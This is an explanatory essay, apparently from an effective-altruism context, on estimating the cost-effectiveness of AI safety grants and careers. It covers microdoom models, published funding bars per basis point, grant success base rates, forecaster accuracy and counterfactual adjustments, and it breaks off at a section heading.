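A set of deliberately simple models on the EA Forum estimates how much risk one more AI safety career removes. The main version assumes diminishing returns. If N people work in the field, S is the ideal size of the field, and R is the risk that a field of that size would remove, then:

**total risk removed = R × ln N ÷ ln S**

The formula gives zero for a field of one person and R for a field of S people. In between, every doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk. The effect of one more career is the total for N + 1 people minus the total for N:

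**risk removed by one more career = R × [ln(N + 1) − ln N] ÷ ln S**

When N is large, the bracketed term is almost exactly 1/N, so a newcomer's effect is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the field. The model uses values of 20 percentage points for R, 350 for N and 100,000 for S. The bracketed term is then 0.00285 and ln S is 11.5, so one more career averts just over 49 microdooms.

A 2025 count found about 1,100 people working at AI safety organisations. If N is 1,100, one more career averts about 16 microdooms, a third of the earlier estimate, even though there is no new evidence about whether the research works. A critic pointed out that the count misses people who do safety work at other kinds of organisation. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the field at about 2,000 people, which would lower the estimate to about 9 microdooms.

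The ideal size matters much less, because the formula uses only its logarithm. If the ideal were 10 million people instead of 100,000, the original answer would fall from 49 microdooms to 35. However, the answer is proportional to R, an assumption with no data behind it.

In this formula, R covers all the risk the field removes from its first member onwards, so the model implies that the first 350 people have already removed about 10 percentage points. A modeller who instead thinks that growth from 350 to 100,000 people would remove a further 20 points should divide by ln(100,000/350), or 5.65, which doubles the answer to about 101 microdooms.

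The author also tried two other versions.

| Version | Main assumption | Microdooms per career |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | A field of 100,000 people would remove 20 points of risk | 49 for the next career |
| Linear | Growing from 350 people to 10,000 would remove 10 points, in equal steps | 10 for the next career |
| Pareto | The present 350 people remove 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of it | Mean 286, median 31 |

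In the linear version, the 9,650 new people all contribute equally. In the logarithmic version, the same growth would account for only about 6 points, but the earliest newcomers would contribute most of them, so its figure for the next career is higher than the linear version's. The Pareto version divides up the effect of people already in the field, so its mean of 286 is a poor estimate of what another person would add. A few exceptional careers pull that mean above even the 90th percentile of 269.

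The author concluded that one more career averts at least one microdoom in all three versions. But all three assume that the field removes, or could remove, 10 to 20 percentage points of risk, so their agreement is weak evidence. Sempere's own range for the risk the field had removed started at 0.01 percentage points, or 100 microdooms. Divided among 350 people, that is less than a third of a microdoom each, before allowing for diminishing returns.

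### Why returns might be logarithmic

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a better reason than convenience for using the logarithm. He considers problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't estimate even to within a factor of ten. He assumes that work on each problem achieves nothing until the total reaches a threshold, D, which solves the problem completely.

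Nobody knows D, but someone may be able to say that it lies between a low figure x and a high figure y. If they have no idea of its scale, it is reasonable to consider D as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. This is a log-uniform distribution, and it leads directly to:

**chance of success by the time z resources are spent = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)**

Suppose a problem will take between 1,000 and 1 million researcher-years. Each doubling of the total work then adds ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000, or 10 percentage points, to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years adds as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. Any single problem is still all or nothing, so the chance of success rises smoothly only because we don't know how much work the problem needs.

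If z resources have gone into the problem without success, the chance that one more unit solves it is 1 ÷ [z × ln(y/z)]. In this example, that is about 1 in 6,900 after 1,000 researcher-years and 1 in 46,000 after 10,000. The least reliable input is y, but the logarithm limits how much an error in it changes the result. At 10,000 researcher-years, raising y from 1 million to 100 million only halves the estimated chance.

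In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt turns this chance into an expected benefit. When the problem's funding is growing steadily, the benefit of one more dollar is roughly p × B ÷ [R₀ × ln(y/z)]. Here p is the chance that the problem is solvable with y resources, B is the annual benefit of a solution, R₀ is current annual spending, and z is total spending so far. For nuclear fusion, he guesses a benefit of $1 trillion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level, which gives $22 of benefit per dollar. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* recommends this formula only for problems that people could plausibly solve within a decade or two.

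The assumption of total ignorance can fail. If a problem includes a long, predictable stretch of work, early spending has almost no chance of solving it. If a slow but certain method exists, the chance of success jumps when spending reaches the cost of that method. AI safety also differs from Cotton-Barratt's central examples because it may not be a single problem, and because a solution reduces risk only if developers use it in time. His argument makes logarithmic returns a sensible starting point for the field, but R can't be derived from it.

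According to *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a flatter curve for GiveWell's spending. Each time spending doubles, the value of the next dollar halves on a logarithmic curve and falls by about 23% on the flatter one. If AI safety careers followed the flatter curve, growth from 350 people to 1,100 would have cut the value of the next career from 49 microdooms to 32, compared with 16 on the logarithmic curve.

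People who accept logarithmic returns can also disagree widely about how solvable a problem is. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that logarithmic returns keep the tractability of most problems within a factor of 100, a range as wide as the one in the invented grant.

### Using a figure per doubling

Some modellers skip R and the ideal size and instead guess how much of the remaining risk each doubling of research removes. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (Hazem, 2026) cites a forum commenter's suggestion of 5–10% per doubling. Hazem is less confident in this input than in any other and notes that nobody has measured it.

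This version is easier to apply to a one-year grant than a career model is. Suppose the total risk is 10%, the field has done 5,500 researcher-years of work so far, and each doubling of that work removes 5% of the risk. A doubling then averts 0.5 percentage points of risk, or 5,000 microdooms, and one more researcher-year averts 5,000 ÷ (5,500 × ln 2), or about 1.3 microdooms. With a counterfactual share of 30%, the hypothetical grant averts 0.39 microdooms and costs about $25.4 million per basis point, slightly above the $25 million threshold. If each doubling removes 10% of the risk instead, the grant costs $12.7 million per basis point, well below the threshold.

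The bottom-up estimate of $16.7 million lies between these two figures, which is mildly reassuring. But the estimates of "5–10%" and "40 microdooms" were probably based on similar intuitions about how much research can help.

The answer also depends on the total risk. Hazem had attributed a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but one of its members pointed out that the group's actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Because each doubling removes a fixed share of the risk, using 25% instead of 0.75% multiplies the value of every researcher-year by 33. Hazem left the post unchanged and added a warning that other numbers in it were probably wrong too.

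### What a basis point is worth and what to pay for it

Once a modeller has an estimate in basis points, the funder has to decide whether the price is acceptable. People often confuse this with how much a basis point is worth. Sempere estimated that good headphones were worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him in better mental health and productivity, but he still shouldn't pay $6,000 for a pair, because shops sell excellent ones for under $500.

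Reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people in expectation. Good health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so buying the same benefit from them would cost $4 billion, even without counting future generations. SoGive's similar calculation gives £4 billion. When SoGive also counts everyone who might live in a very long future, its highest figure is £2.5 × 10^55, far more than all the money in the world, which is at most about £10^14.

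A funder needs to know what a basis point of existential risk reduction is worth when comparing AI safety with malaria nets, but what else the money could buy when choosing between two AI safety grants. If other projects remove a basis point for $25 million, paying $4 billion for one means giving up 160, provided that many good projects exist. One respondent to Zhang calculated values of $70 billion to $100 trillion by including future generations. A follow-up comment noted that these are only upper limits, because cheaper ways to reduce risk are probably available.

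### Published funding bars

The table lists published bars, from strictest to most lenient. Most come from answers to Zhang's question about how much funders should be willing to pay to remove one basis point of existential risk.

| Who | Dollars per basis point | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, low threshold | $5.4 million | Divided all the money available by all the risk |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | $25 million | Asked when he would be reluctant to trade in either direction |
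| Sempere, middle threshold | $27 million | Estimated what AI safety research has cost per basis point |
| William Kiely | $34–340 million | Worked backwards from another person's view of the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Linchuan Zhang | $100 million, or $300 million if urgent | Started from a project that funders had come to support |
| Simon Skade | $154 million | Guessed how much risk would rise if funders lost $2 billion |
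| Oliver Habryka | $1 billion | Gut estimate |
| Sempere, high threshold | $3 billion | Costed the largest effort humanity could plausibly make |
| Ajeya Cotra | $20 billion | Took a deliberately cautious estimate from biosecurity |

Sempere thinks a project that beats the low threshold deserves enthusiastic funding. For example, if funders had $20 billion and faced a 40% risk, they could spend $5 million on each of the 4,000 basis points of risk and eliminate it entirely. This threshold rises in proportion to the money available, so a figure from several years ago may now be too strict.

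A project that beats the middle threshold is better value than ordinary technical safety research, which could use the money instead. The $27 million is a median. Sempere also lists a mean of about $94 billion, but dividing before averaging inflates it. Averaging the effect per dollar instead gives about $7.4 million. The invented grant, at $16.7 million, beats the median but not the $7.4 million figure, which is the one that matters for expected value.

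For the high threshold, Sempere imagined employing 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to bring the risk from 100% to zero. He would definitely reject any project that costs more per basis point than this. A funder can use the three thresholds to reject very poor projects and approve outstanding ones, but the high threshold is more than 500 times the low one, and many plausible grants fall between them.

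Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave her figure in an interview as "$200 trillion per world saved", which is $20 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points in a world saved. She was describing research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Her team wanted a cautious lower limit on how much good a very large longtermist budget could do, so the figure is an upper limit on the cost of a basis point. She also believed that work on AI risk was better value, so a funder who used $20 billion as a bar for AI grants would approve almost anything.

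Habryka's $1 billion figure also applies to spending on a larger scale than funders had reached. He thought they were already supporting much better projects than that, but saw little hope of expanding those projects without losing their advantage. The bar for funders' next dollar should therefore be much higher than the bar for the last dollar of their fortune.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. Stein-Perlman began with $50 million because he felt comfortable saying that this much well-directed money could buy a basis point. He then imagined taking money away from AI safety in exchange for one basis point, found he would refuse to give up $50 million, and halved his answer to $25 million.

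People also use different definitions of existential risk. Zhang counted any event that permanently destroys more than half of humanity's potential, while Kiely counted only extinction in the next 100 years. The period matters because reducing risk by a basis point this century is very different from reducing it by a basis point over all time. SoGive considers a future of up to 800,000 years with the same risk in every century. To raise humanity's chance of surviving all of it to just one in 10,000, people would have to cut the risk per century from one in six to about one in 900.

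In 2022, Zhang added that the $100 million and $1 billion figures were off-the-cuff, that a basis point probably costs more, and that too many people might rely on them. SoGive quoted this warning when it reused the answers to propose a range of $100 million to $5.17 billion. Its list also included some of Sempere's estimates of what a basis point is worth, which run into the trillions and raise the upper end of the range.

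### Work that raises risk

The conversions above all assume that safety research helps or does nothing. One reader of *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* warned that the whole field, like the invented grant's technique, could create false confidence. Sempere's larger worry is that the field's total effect may be negative if the community around AI safety, which played a part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, sped up dangerous work enough by doing so. A top-down model would then give each new project a share of the harm. Sempere counted only the benefits in his model because he considered technical research relatively harmless.

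Rethink Priorities built the possibility of harm into its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a 2023 tool for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Each simulation randomly selects whether a project works, does nothing or backfires, whereas many models just multiply the project's value by its chance of success.

One of the tool's examples is a small project on AI misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. By default, the project has a 96.4% chance of making no difference. If it does make a difference, it has a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of raising it, and a harmful project does 30% as much harm as a helpful one does good. Out of 1,000 such projects, about 25 would help and 11 would do harm, but the harm would cancel only about an eighth of the benefit.

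The result depends mostly on the assumed size of the harm. If each failure did as much harm as a success did good, failures would cancel 43% of the benefit. If each did more than about 2.3 times as much harm, the average project would make the world more dangerous, even though most projects with any effect would still help.

The same odds would change the decision on the invented grant. Suppose adoption has a 70% chance of removing 40 microdooms and a 30% chance of adding 12. The average reduction from adoption falls to about 24 microdooms, and the cost rises from $16.7 million to $27.3 million per basis point, just above the bar. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the cost would be about $42 million per basis point.

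When the tool's users allow for a very long future, its estimates for existential risk projects swing between positive and negative from one run to the next, even with 150,000 simulations. The swings come from having too few samples and are not evidence that the projects do harm. A grant that averts 0.6 microdooms would prevent a catastrophe in fewer than one in a million simulated worlds, so a run of 150,000 would probably include none. Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilises after billions of simulations. A modeller can avoid the problem by calculating the change in probability directly, as the basic formula does.

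Drawing more samples would not correct for a correlation that the model omits. Rethink Priorities warns that projects' expected value could become hugely negative if they were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would otherwise spread quickly through space. A model that measures results only in microdooms would not show this, because all catastrophes count as equally bad in that unit.

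Asking a specialist may not settle whether a project is dangerous. According to *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, some people's work probably does more harm than good, but everyone seems to disagree about whose work that is.

### What would narrow the estimates

Some of the disagreement would be easy to remove. Estimates of the field's size differ by a factor of about two because people count different kinds of worker, and an agreed definition would resolve the difference. Modellers could also state whether they mean extinction or any existential catastrophe, over what period, and whether they are estimating an average effect or the effect of the next dollar.

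SoGive recommends surveying funders, charities and experts about the bar. It would be more useful to ask each person the question in both directions, as Stein-Perlman asked himself, and to collect all the answers before sharing any. This would separate real disagreement from differences in wording, though it could not show that the typical answer was right.

Large funders could help by naming the weakest grants they would still make. A reader of SoGive's post suggested that Open Philanthropy do this and then estimate how much those grants reduce the risk of extinction by 2050. Even if other funders rejected the estimate, they would have real projects to compare theirs with.

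For the bottom-up method, researchers can test a technique on failures in current AI systems. If it catches 30% of them, that gives some support to a guess that it would prevent 2% of catastrophic failures, but people would still have to judge how well it would work on more capable systems.

Funders can also add up the claimed effects of all their grants and check whether the sum exceeds the total risk. Another reader of SoGive's post thought that efforts to slow AI development could remove a basis point for $1 million. If $1 billion of spending were that effective, it would remove 10 percentage points of risk, which is all of it if the risk is 10%. Some projects might be that effective, but they could not absorb much money at that price. At the invented grant's $16.7 million per basis point, $1 billion would remove 0.6 percentage points.

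## How often funded research projects succeed

The chance of success is one of the easier inputs for a funder to check. The hypothetical AI safety grant had an assumed 20% chance of success. If the true chance is 10%, the expected effect falls to 0.3 microdooms and the cost rises to about $33 million per basis point, which is above the $25 million bar. The grant meets the bar only if its chance of success is at least 13.3%, so the funder needs an estimate accurate enough to distinguish 10% from 20%.

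### Starting from similar projects

Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a set of past projects similar to the new one. They take the share that succeeded, called the base rate, and adjust it for the particular project, as Coefficient Giving's staff do with drug trials.

A modeller can make the adjustment for a team by estimating how much more common its strengths were among projects that succeeded than among those that failed. Suppose 20% of similar projects succeeded, odds of 1 to 4, and half of the successful teams had done this kind of work before, compared with a quarter of the unsuccessful ones. Experience was twice as common among the successes, so an experienced team's odds double to 2 to 4, a 33% chance. The same figures give an inexperienced team a 14% chance. The invented grant would cost $10 million per basis point with the experienced team and about $23 million with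 the inexperienced one.

Modellers can easily adjust a base rate too far. Experienced researchers also tend to have better references and clearer plans, so doubling the odds for each of these three strengths counts much of the same evidence three times. If the reference class consists of projects that a selective funder chose, the base rate already reflects good teams, and only an unusually good one justifies a higher estimate.

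The modeller also has to choose a reference class. The invented grant could be classed as a one-year AI safety project, a small grant to a few people, or a piece of academic-style research. A narrower class resembles the project more closely but contains fewer cases, and AI safety funders have published so few outcomes that a modeller has to use data from other fields.

### What counts as success

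Medicine has some of the best records of what happens after a promising result. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 101 articles, published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a major clinical use. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in a randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one positive result. Five were licensed for use, and one came into wide use. The success rate is therefore about 27%, 19%, 5% or 1%, depending on which of these outcomes counts as success.

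*Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions obtain regulatory approval for human applications* (2024) found a similar drop. Of 281 therapies with at least ten years to develop, 50% reached a human study, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% won approval. The approval rate was 20% for cancer therapies and 1% for circulatory disease therapies, but the sample included only 15 cancer therapies.

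Counting indirect uses raises the success rate further. *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (2017) reports that about 10% of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lead directly to a patent, but 30% produce articles that later patents cite.

The next term in the formula has to be conditional on success as the modeller defines it. In the invented grant, success means that the technique works, and the 25% chance of adoption applies only to techniques that work. A modeller who used the 5% licensing rate as the chance of success and then multiplied by 25% for adoption would count the difficulty of adoption twice and get a cost of $67 million per basis point. The opposite mistake is to use the share of projects that finish and publish, which may be very high, without allowing for published techniques that don't work.

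### A review of 23 Long-Term Future Fund grants

The closest thing to a base rate for small speculative grants comes from Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He looked at the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, after they had had at least two years to produce results. He worked mostly alone, searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two forums, and aimed for "80% of value in 20% of the time". He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

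| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with unknown outcomes had done so too, the figure would be 74%. Those six made up 26% of the grants but received 36% of the money, so the gap in the evidence is larger when measured by money. Sempere first took silence as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some grantees, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

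He describes the result as a "30 to 40% success rate" and doesn't explain why this is lower than 48%. Counting all 28 grants would give a success rate of 39% by number of grants and 33% by amount of money, but would treat the five he never evaluated as failures.

None of these percentages should be used as the chance of success in the formula. Sempere judged each grant against what it set out to do, so a project with modest aims could do "as well as expected" by achieving very little. He rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, as more successful than expected. Miles's nine videos since the grant averaged 107,000 views, compared with about 20,000 before. Sempere thought the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos led to new researchers, donors or wider social change, and it was still uncertain whether they would. He rated a $50,000 grant for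 a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected, because the centre had survived and the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier.

If a modeller entered 48% for the invented grant anyway, the estimated cost would fall to about $7 million per basis point. The grant would look more than twice as good because the modeller had used the probability that a project goes about as well as expected in place of the probability that the technique works.

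The review is more useful for adjusting an estimate. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better, which supports giving such applicants higher odds. However, Sempere knew who the grantees were when he judged their results. He also points out that funding only proven people means newcomers must first work for free.

### What happened to ACX Grants

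Scott Alexander's ACX Grants programme spent about $3 million over its first two rounds on science, advocacy, start-ups and other projects. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he was disappointed to find that people with conventional credentials, working in high-status ways, usually did better than "small scrappy startups". One of his best grantees was an animal-welfare organisation that already had Open Philanthropy's support and whose founder had been to Yale and worked at Google. Exceptions included the prediction market Manifold.

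This finding comes from one person's impressions, without a count of how each group did. In a comment on *Mo Putera's Quick takes* (Putera, 2023), Nick Laing suggested that Alexander may have confused the founder's credentials with the size of the organisation. A funder would want to separate the two before raising the odds for every applicant from a famous university. Credentialled applicants may also find it easier to get money elsewhere, which lowers the counterfactual share.

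Alexander's other lesson is more directly relevant to how a modeller defines success. He had sometimes thought a project was a cool idea but worried that it might stop at an interesting intermediate result. He now thinks the worry was correct in almost every case and that he should have taken it more seriously. He was least sure about the science grants, because many grantees could point to published papers but he couldn't tell whether anything useful had changed.

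Some outcomes were hard to classify even years later. One grant supported a ballot measure to bring approval voting to Seattle. The city council put a rival reform on the ballot, possibly to sabotage the measure, and the rival reform passed. Alexander asked whether this counted as a success. Another grant went to a team building software to check the design of drug trials. The team made its method about 10 million times more efficient, then switched to AI safety research. A funder that had written only "20% chance of success" would struggle to judge whether either grant had succeeded.

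### How accurate funders' forecasts are

If staff make specific predictions about each grant, a funder can check their judgement without agreeing on one definition of success. An internal review of about 1,000 such predictions at Coefficient Giving found that staff were slightly too optimistic. Hickman reports that events they had given about a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time.

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined 743 predictions that staff had scored as true or false. The predicted probabilities were reasonably accurate overall. Events rated above 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight of them.

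The staff were worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Prieto measured this partly with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, about the same as untrained volunteers in a well-known forecasting tournament. They had spent seconds or minutes on most of the forecasts.

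If 20% of a funder's projects succeed, a grantmaker who gives every project a 20% chance of success will be perfectly calibrated, meaning that projects succeed as often as predicted. But those forecasts don't help the grantmaker choose between projects.

Cutting the invented grant's 20% by an eighth, in line with the drop from 40% to 35%, would raise the cost to $19 million per basis point, still within the bar. But low forecasts may need the opposite correction. In the 2022 data, the events that staff rated least likely had an average forecast of 6% but happened 12% of the time. Many of the predictions were also about things like hiring staff or renewing a grant, and the people who made them usually scored them too. The predictions are therefore better evidence that a funder can keep track of its forecasts than of how often research works.

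### How well reviewers predict results

Government funders have far more data, because they ask experts to score applications and can later count the publications. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) analysed 102,740 funded grants that reviewers had placed in the top fifth. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

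Reviewers' scores seem to predict outcomes better when they cover a wider range. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) compares this result with an earlier study of 130,000 NIH grants, in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. Reviewers may be able to recognise the top 2% and the weak applications, but not rank those in between. The result at the top may also be due to famous researchers attracting both high scores and citations.

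Neither study could include applications that the NIH rejected. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, add that the few grants funded despite worse scores were not a random selection, and that staff negotiated with applicants to fix problems the reviewers found. The low correlation among funded grants therefore does not mean that a lottery among all applicants would do as well.

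Reviewers also disagree with each other. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which only 17% to 37% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores came from differences between applications. At those levels, a funder would need to average the scores of 6 to 15 reviewers per application for differences between applications to account for 75% of the variation in the averages. The paper's own analysis of 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders found moderate reliability. Very little of the disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently harsher than others, so adjusting for harshness would do little to reduce it.

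A small fund has reason to distrust small differences in estimated chances of success. At one Norwegian funder, a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 29%, which implies about 55% for the average of three reviewers. A grantmaker who gives one decent project a 20% chance of success and another 25% probably can't tell them apart. Yet a difference nearly too small to judge can decide whether a grant is worth making, since the invented grant fails the expected-value test at a 13% chance of success.

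### Language models as predictors

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can predict research results better than experts. The researchers gave experts and models two ideas for the same AI research goal and asked which would score higher on standard tests. On 45 pairs, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and allowed to look up papers, was right 64.4% of the time. The lead was only seven pairs, but the system also got 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs right, and 63.6% on unpublished projects that it could not have seen. Models without the special training did no better than chance.

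*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a far smaller model. After training, the model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training.

Predicting an exact result is harder than choosing between two ideas. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models and human experts could predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models got 14–26% right and experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered least predictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% however predictable they judged the outcome to be. A funder could therefore ask a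 specialist how predictable a project's outcome is, as well as how likely the project is to work.

Models can also imitate reviewers, which is a different skill from predicting results. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had small open-weight models score 2,267 applications to two British research funders. The best model's scores correlated at 0.19 with an individual reviewer's, not far below the 0.24 between two reviewers. Since reviewers predict results poorly, agreeing with them is weak evidence that a model can identify projects that will succeed.

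All the models in these studies are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so the results probably understate what a funder could achieve now. Even a modestly accurate predictor could change a decision. Suppose one correctly classifies 64% of the projects that succeed and 64% of those that fail. If it predicts that the invented grant will succeed, the chance of success rises from 20% to 31% and the cost falls to about $11 million per basis point. If it predicts failure, the chance falls to 12% and the cost rises to $27 million, which is too high to meet the bar. But a safety technique needs more than a good result on a standard test to succeed, and nobody has trained a predictor on the records of AI safety grants, which barely exist.

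### Why a few dozen grants reveal little

Even perfect records of 23 grants would leave the base rate uncertain. If exactly three of the 23 had produced a technique that worked, that result would have had a 22% chance at a true rate of 10% and a 16% chance at a true rate of 20%. The evidence would hardly favour either rate, although the invented grant passes only at the higher one.

Rare large successes are even harder to learn about. If one grant in 100 is a large success, a fund that makes 23 grants has a 79% chance of seeing none. It would need to make about 300 grants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

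When rare hits provide much of the value, a fund with a lower success rate can make more valuable grants on average. In a hypothetical bold fund, 30% of grants achieve a modest success worth one unit and 1% are hits worth 100 units, so the average grant is worth 1.3 units. In a cautious fund, 50% of grants achieve a modest success and none are hits, so the average is 0.5 units. A reviewer who examined 23 grants from each would expect about 7 successes at the bold fund and 11 or 12 at the cautious one, and would usually see no hits at either. The cautious fund would look better, though its grants are worth less than half as much on average.

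Sempere found the 30–40% success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the Long-Term Future Fund had taken the right amount of risk. The rate is consistent with either view, because a fund that makes good risky bets and a fund that chooses badly will both have many failures. The value of a fund's grants can also be concentrated in a few projects. Alexander estimated that the start-ups ACX Grants had supported were worth roughly $50 million in total, but could find only three that had reached $1 million.

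### Records that would help

A funder can learn more from each grant by recording a separate prediction for each step before deciding whether to fund it. The record for the invented grant might look like this.

| Step | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Finishing | 85% chance that the team releases its code and results by March 2028 |
| Working | 20% chance that the technique catches at least half of the failures in an outside group's test by June 2028 |
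| Adoption | If it works, 25% chance that a leading AI developer uses it in a released model by June 2030 |

Dates and thresholds matter because they make a forecast possible to judge. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many old long-range forecasts were too vague to judge. Precise forecasts still take time to resolve. When GiveWell put its forecasts into one database, 198 of the 660 it had made between 2021 and 2023 had results.

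Someone other than the grantmaker should score the predictions and ask grantees what they produced instead of relying on a web search. The scorer should also record the size of each result on a fixed scale, with a category for exceptional successes. The grantees' own ratings in Astral Codex Ten's *acx grants project updates* ran from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning "about as well as expected", so they have the same weakness as Sempere's categories.

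Funders should also track what happens to some of the applicants they reject. Otherwise, a funder can learn how often its chosen projects succeed but not whether its grantmakers chose better than chance. One small fund will rarely have enough grants to estimate a base rate, so several funds would need to use the same definitions and pool their results. They could do this without naming any grantee.

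## How much of a result is due to the grant

The invented AI safety grant has a counterfactual share of 30%, but that percentage alone doesn't show which adjustments the modeller has made. Another funder might have paid for the project, or another team might have found the same technique a few years later. The modeller may also want to divide the credit if the result needed a funder, a research team and an AI developer willing to use the technique, because each of them could claim the whole result. Each of these adjustments can change the estimate severalfold.

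### Would another funder have paid?

Before any adjustment, the invented $100,000 grant removes an expected 2 microdooms of risk. If there is a 70% chance that another funder would have paid, the grant has only a 30% chance of making a difference, so its expected effect is 0.6 microdooms and the cost is $16.7 million per basis point.

That calculation ignores what happens to the other funder's money. If the first funder pays, the other still has $100,000 to spend elsewhere. This is funding displacement, or "funging" in GiveWell's term. A modeller can include it as follows:

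**counterfactual share = 1 − p × (1 − r)**

Here p is the chance that another funder would have paid, and r is the good that funder's money does elsewhere divided by the good it would have done in this project. If the freed money does half as much good elsewhere, the share of the result due to the grant rises from 30% to 65%.

| Chance another funder would have paid | Value of the freed money elsewhere | Counterfactual share | Cost per basis point |
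|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Nothing | 30% | $16.7 million |
| 70% | Half as much | 65% | $7.7 million |
| 70% | Just as much | 100% | $5 million |
| 90% | Nothing | 10% | $50 million |
| 90% | A fifth as much | 28% | $17.9 million |

When the freed money does just as much good elsewhere, it doesn't matter which funder pays for which project. If the other funder would spend it on something harmful, r is negative and the share falls below 30%.

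The essay *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* argues that charities give too little attention to r. Its author has worked at charities that got at least 80% of their money from a single funder, and thinks such funders would often have found another good use for the money. A new project that takes money from a thoughtful funder may therefore add much less than its results suggest.

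GiveWell has applied similar reasoning to other people's time. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes a 50% discount on the value of the time teachers spend handing out deworming tablets, because the teachers would probably have used it less productively otherwise.

Founders Pledge has modelled displacement by treating like-minded funders as one community that spends a shared budget on the most cost-effective projects first. Suppose the budget runs out at projects costing $25 million per basis point. Before adjustment, the invented grant costs $5 million per basis point, so the community would fund it whatever any one donor did. A donor who gives it $100,000 in effect pays for the next project on the list, which removes 0.4 microdooms. The share of the result due to the grant is therefore 20%, and after this adjustment the grant only just meets the bar.

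In this model, a donor gains nothing by choosing carefully among projects above the line, because the community would fund them all anyway. In practice, funders disagree about which projects are good and don't hear about many of them, so a grantmaker who finds a strong applicant before anyone else can reasonably assume a much higher share of the result than one who adds money to a well-known organisation.

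### Would another team have produced the result?

Even if no other funder would have paid for this project, another team might have reached the same result later. Coefficient Giving's health staff account for this with a speed-up, the number of years by which a grant brings a benefit forward. Hickman gives a default of five years. Staff use a shorter speed-up in active fields, where someone else is more likely to solve the problem, and a longer one in neglected fields.

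A drug that arrives five years early saves lives in each of those years, but an AI safety technique that arrives early reduces existential risk only if the danger arises before another team would have finished the technique, or if researchers use the head start to develop something better.

Suppose the danger is equally likely to arise at any time in the 20 years after developers adopt the invented grant's technique. If another team would have produced an equally good technique two years later, the grant matters in 10% of cases and costs $50 million per basis point. If the other team would have been five years later, the grant matters in 25% of cases and costs $20 million per basis point, which meets the bar. Five years is probably too generous for a problem that several teams are already working on.

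The modeller has to combine the speed-up with the chance that another funder would have paid. If that chance is 70%, the freed money does no good elsewhere, and the speed-up is five years, the grant's share of the result is 30% × 25%, or 7.5%. The cost is then about $67 million per basis point. The grant would still have met the bar with either adjustment alone.

### The three guesses in the lead-paint model

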